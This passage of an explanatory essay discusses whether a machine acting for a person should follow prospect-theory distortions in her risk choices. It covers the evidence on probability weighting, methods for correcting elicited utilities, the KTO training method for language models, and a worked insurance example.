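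However, careless answers could produce all three results. Suppose that four people in five value every mirror correctly and the fifth picks a random amount between $0 and $25. The median is correct, but the mean is $4.50 for a mirror worth $2.50 and $20.50 for one worth $22.50. For the cheaper mirror, 90% of the random answers are too high, which is the direction prospect theory predicts. People who answer carelessly about mirrors are probably careless about lotteries too, which would create a correlation.

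The same problem could affect older evidence for prospect theory, including the 1992 study, which also used lists of sure amounts. A direct choice between two options is safer because random answers push the result towards 50%. Data Colada describes an experiment of this kind by Wu, in which people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when choosing between lotteries, but not between mirrors. Oprea cites one by Vieider (2023) in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries. Until someone explains why the two experiments differ, it is unclear how much of the pattern depends on risk.

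Even a pattern that appears only with risk could be a mistake. *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025) points out that Kahneman and Tversky called the consequences of their theory "normatively unacceptable" in 1979 and derived the theory partly from general principles of perception. Wakker therefore thinks that Oprea's results support prospect theory as a description of choice. He attributes much of the dispute to the word "preference", which Oprea uses only for what is relevant to a person's welfare and most economists use for whatever she chooses. If he is right, a machine's designer can accept CPT's forecasts and still reject its weights as a guide to what the woman wants.

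### Second thoughts

The weights may arise because people aren't sure how to value a gamble. Oprea credits Enke and Graeber (2023) with showing that such doubts, which they call cognitive uncertainty, can produce the fourfold pattern when people also fall back on a default answer. Enke and Graeber asked people how confident they were in their decisions and made some problems more complex. They traced much of probability weighting, as well as errors in forecasting and updating beliefs, to this uncertainty.

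The idea is easy to put in numbers. Let p be the true probability, u the person's uncertainty from 0 to 1, and 50% her default. She then acts as if the probability were

(1 − u) · p + u · 50%

With u at 0.06, a 1% chance counts as about 4%, the same as the 1992 weight. An 80% chance counts as 78%, so the example explains the fear of rare losses better than it explains the choice of the sure $100. Oprea's results partly fit this account, because participants who thought they had probably chosen badly showed stronger distortions with both lotteries and mirrors.

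Moving towards a default can be sensible when a calculation is hard. If the woman isn't sure that she has understood the odds, a moderate guess may protect her from a worse error. But a machine that can easily calculate the expected loss has no reason to copy her shortcut. It could show her the calculation and see whether she still wants the cover.

A more direct test is whether people revise their choices. Oprea cites two such studies, by Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) and by Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2023), as evidence that people prefer the axioms of expected utility but fail to follow them when choosing between lotteries. He also cites experiments in which the Allais paradox and probability weighting weakened with experience. Because people themselves prefer the axioms, this evidence is a better reason to call the distortions mistakes than a mathematical proof that they are inconsistent.

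The evidence is still not conclusive. A principle can sound reasonable until someone sees what it implies, so a person who has endorsed both a principle and a choice that conflicts with it could give up either one. Some people may also revise a choice because they think the experimenter wants them to. Even when experience weakens a distortion, judgement may not become accurate, since people who learn the odds by sampling often give rare events too little weight.

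### Recovering a utility from distorted answers

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, offer a method for advisers who think people should maximise expected utility but know that they don't. An adviser usually asks a person a few questions about gambles and calculates her utilities as if her answers followed expected utility. But probability weighting and loss aversion distort those answers, so the adviser builds the distortions into the advice. Bleichrodt and colleagues instead use prospect theory to correct for the distortions when calculating her utilities, and then apply expected utility to the result.

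For example, suppose an adviser wants to know how much $600 is worth to a client on a scale where $0 has a utility of 0 and $1,000 has a utility of 1. He can ask her what chance of winning $1,000 she would find as good as a sure $600. If she says 90%, the standard calculation gives $600 a utility of 0.90.

But she may take the sure $600 as her reference point, so that the gamble offers a gain of $400 and a loss of $600. If U is the utility of $600 and p is the chance she named, her answer means that the gain and the loss balance:

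w⁺(p) · (1 − U) = λ · w⁻(1 − p) · U

Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ · w⁻(1 − p))

With the 1992 medians, this is 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170), or about 0.65.

The adviser could also ask her which sure amount would be as good as an 85% chance of $1,000. Suppose she says $600 again. Neither outcome is a loss, so loss aversion doesn't matter, and the utility of $600 is just the weight she gives an 85% chance.

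| Question | Standard utility of $600 | Corrected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of $1,000 that equals a sure $600 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Sure amount that equals an 85% chance of $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

If she now has to choose between a sure $600 and a 75% chance of $1,000, the sure amount is better by either standard figure, but the gamble is better by the corrected one.

Bleichrodt and colleagues found that the correction removed the discrepancies between the two kinds of question. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, found something similar for health. They asked people to value three states of imperfect health by the risk they would accept for a cure and by the years of life they would give up for one. The two methods gave different values until the researchers measured and corrected for loss aversion, probability weighting and the curvature of utility over years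 of life. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement*, found that prospect theory improved on expected utility when people compared a gamble with a sure outcome, but not when they compared two gambles. A machine could therefore avoid some of the distortion by asking people to compare two gambles, without estimating how large the distortion is.

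Agreement between two methods shows that the correction is consistent, but not that the recovered utility is what the person cares about. The answer also depends heavily on λ. At 1.31, the lower of the disputed estimates, the first question would give a utility of 0.76, and the advice would switch back to the sure $600. The two questions would then give different results, so the adviser would at least have a sign that the parameters might not fit this client. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend their correction for cases in which the adviser can't discuss the biases with the client, but a machine that talks to its user can often discuss them.

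A deeper objection is that expected utility may not be what remains once the errors are gone. *Debiasing or regularisation?* describes expected utility as a simple formula that captures three psychological effects. People prefer better outcomes, higher chances of getting them and, other things being equal, less risk. Prospect theory predicts better because it adds loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity to probabilities. If all five effects are of the same kind, removing two makes the woman's choices more regular but may not uncover a preference she had all along. An adviser needs a separate reason to think she would reject those two and keep the others.

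### Training a language model on a prospect-shaped value

The alternative is to optimise the distorted value itself. The best-known example in AI is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains language models on human feedback (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It aims to maximise the value that people get from a model's answers, using a version of prospect theory's value function.

Its main competitor, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. KTO needs only a label for each answer, desirable or undesirable. It compares the model in training with a fixed earlier version, called the reference model, and gives answer y to prompt x the reward

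r = ln( probability of y given x now / probability of y given x in the reference model )

The reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The reference point z₀ is, in theory, the average reward of the model's own answers, which is the KL divergence between the two models. Sampling those answers would be slow, so the program estimates z₀ by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. The value of an answer is then

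v = λ_D · σ(k · (r − z₀)) if it is desirable

v = λ_U · σ(k · (z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and k sets how quickly it flattens. (The paper writes β for k.) The loss for each answer is its λ minus v, so training raises the value. If the model just makes every answer to a prompt more likely to depart from the reference model, z₀ rises too and it makes little progress.

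KTO keeps the reference point and diminishing sensitivity but drops much of the rest of CPT. It has no probability weights, because people don't see the full range of answers a model might give. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function because it made training unstable. By default, λ_D and λ_U are both 1, so there is no loss aversion. These coefficients also weight desirable and undesirable answers rather than the two sides of the reference point, and one of their main uses is to correct for having more examples of one kind of answer.

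The researchers tested the design by changing one part at a time. The table gives scores on a set of school mathematics problems, GSM8K, and a set of difficult reasoning tasks, BIG-Bench Hard:

| Training method | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a curve that is concave everywhere | 42.5 | 43.2 |
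| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with desirable answers given half the weight | 47.0 | 30.5 |

The reference point and the S-shape both helped. The last row comes closest to human loss aversion, since it weights undesirable answers twice as much as desirable ones, and it did much worse on reasoning. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that giving desirable answers equal or slightly greater total weight generally worked best, although they suggest giving undesirable answers more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

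These results don't require the model's users to follow prospect theory. An S-shaped curve reduces the influence of extreme examples on training. With k at 0.1, an answer whose reward is 50 above or below the reference point has about 1/38 of the influence it would have at the reference point, apart from differences in the model's own gradient. If people sometimes label answers wrongly, ignoring extreme cases can help for purely statistical reasons, as the researchers note. They also prove, assuming no loss aversion, that when people disagree about two answers, DPO can end up favouring the minority's choice, while a KTO update favours the majority's.

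*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) later extended KTO to models that generate images, and *MR-Align* (2025) adapted it to make reasoning models more factual. Both emphasise practical advantages such as tolerance of noisy or unbalanced labels. These advantages don't show that the value function matches what people feel, and nobody fits it to the person who will use the model. KTO's value function takes its shape from psychology, but its success as a training method is little evidence of whether a machine should buy the woman's insurance.

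### What each policy does about a rare harm

For that decision, the machine has to specify which parts of her fitted model it will act on. The table shows the most it would pay to remove a 1% chance of losing $10,000:

| What the machine maximises | Most it would pay |
|---|---|
| Her full CPT value, with the 1992 medians | $255 |
| The same value function with true probabilities | $53 |
| Money at face value | $100 |
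| Expected utility, with savings of $12,000 | $213 |
| Expected utility, with savings of $100,000 | $105 |

The last two rows use the logarithm of her total savings as utility. Loss aversion makes no difference in the first two rows because the premium and the harm are both losses.

At $180, the machine buys the cover in the first and fourth rows and refuses it in the others. If the designer corrected only the probabilities, the machine would refuse even cover that cost less than her average loss, because the value function flattens out for large losses and the 1% chance would no longer get extra weight. Removing one distortion and leaving another can therefore be worse than removing neither.

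The last two rows show why her savings matter. If she has $12,000, the loss would leave her with almost nothing, so she has a good reason to pay $180 even if she judges the odds correctly. CPT ignores total wealth, so two women with the same fitted parameters could need opposite advice. Bleichrodt and colleagues' method allows for this in principle because it keeps the curvature of her utility, but its questions would have to cover losses as large as the one she faces.

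Respect for her autonomy is a reason for the machine to buy the cover anyway. It is her money, and people are entitled to make choices that an economist would call mistakes. If she knows that the cover costs $80 more than her average loss and still wants it, a machine that refuses is substituting its own theory of rational choice for hers. But if she believes that the harm is four times as likely as it is, a machine that buys the cover without telling her is respecting a decision she might not have made had she known the true probability. A machine that buys her too much insurance out of respect for her choices would also have to leave people uninsured if they learn about risks from experience and ignore rare harms.

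A concern for welfare doesn't automatically favour removing the distortion either. Over 50 years, the cover would cost $9,000, against average losses of $5,000. But if she would otherwise spend each year worrying about the risk, relief could easily be worth the extra $80 a year. CPT's weights can't show whether it is, because they come from choices, and she may never think about the risk again after refusing the policy. The machine would need to know how she feels during the year.

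Loss aversion is harder to defend on welfare grounds when a machine makes many small decisions. Someone with the median parameters refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200. If a machine refused 100 such independent bets for her, it would give up an average gain of $5,000 to avoid a less than 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money overall. With the same parameters, she would accept all 100 as a single gamble. If she can afford the occasional losses, the machine can therefore improve on her choices without overruling her loss aversion, by applying it to the total and asking whether she agrees.

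People can also be wrong about their own reasons. The woman may say she likes to be safe when she has actually misjudged a small probability, or settled on a moderate figure because the problem was hard. A machine could test this by describing the risk as one household in 100, or by asking how much she would pay to avoid a certain cost of $100 spread over 100 boxes. If she would also pay $180 to avoid that, her answer can't come from a dislike of risk. But the dispute over Oprea's experiment shows that she may simply have misunderstood the second question.

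When the machine can ask, it should show her the premium, the odds and the size of the loss, and follow her answer if she still wants the cover. If it can't ask and buys cover that she would have rejected on reflection, she loses $80 a year on average. If it instead refuses cover that she had good reason to want, she has a 1% chance of losing $10,000 that she might not be able to afford. When the possible harm is rare but this serious, the machine has a good reason to follow her habit until she has had a chance to reconsider it. That reason is much weaker if the premium is $250 and she could easily cover the loss from her savings.
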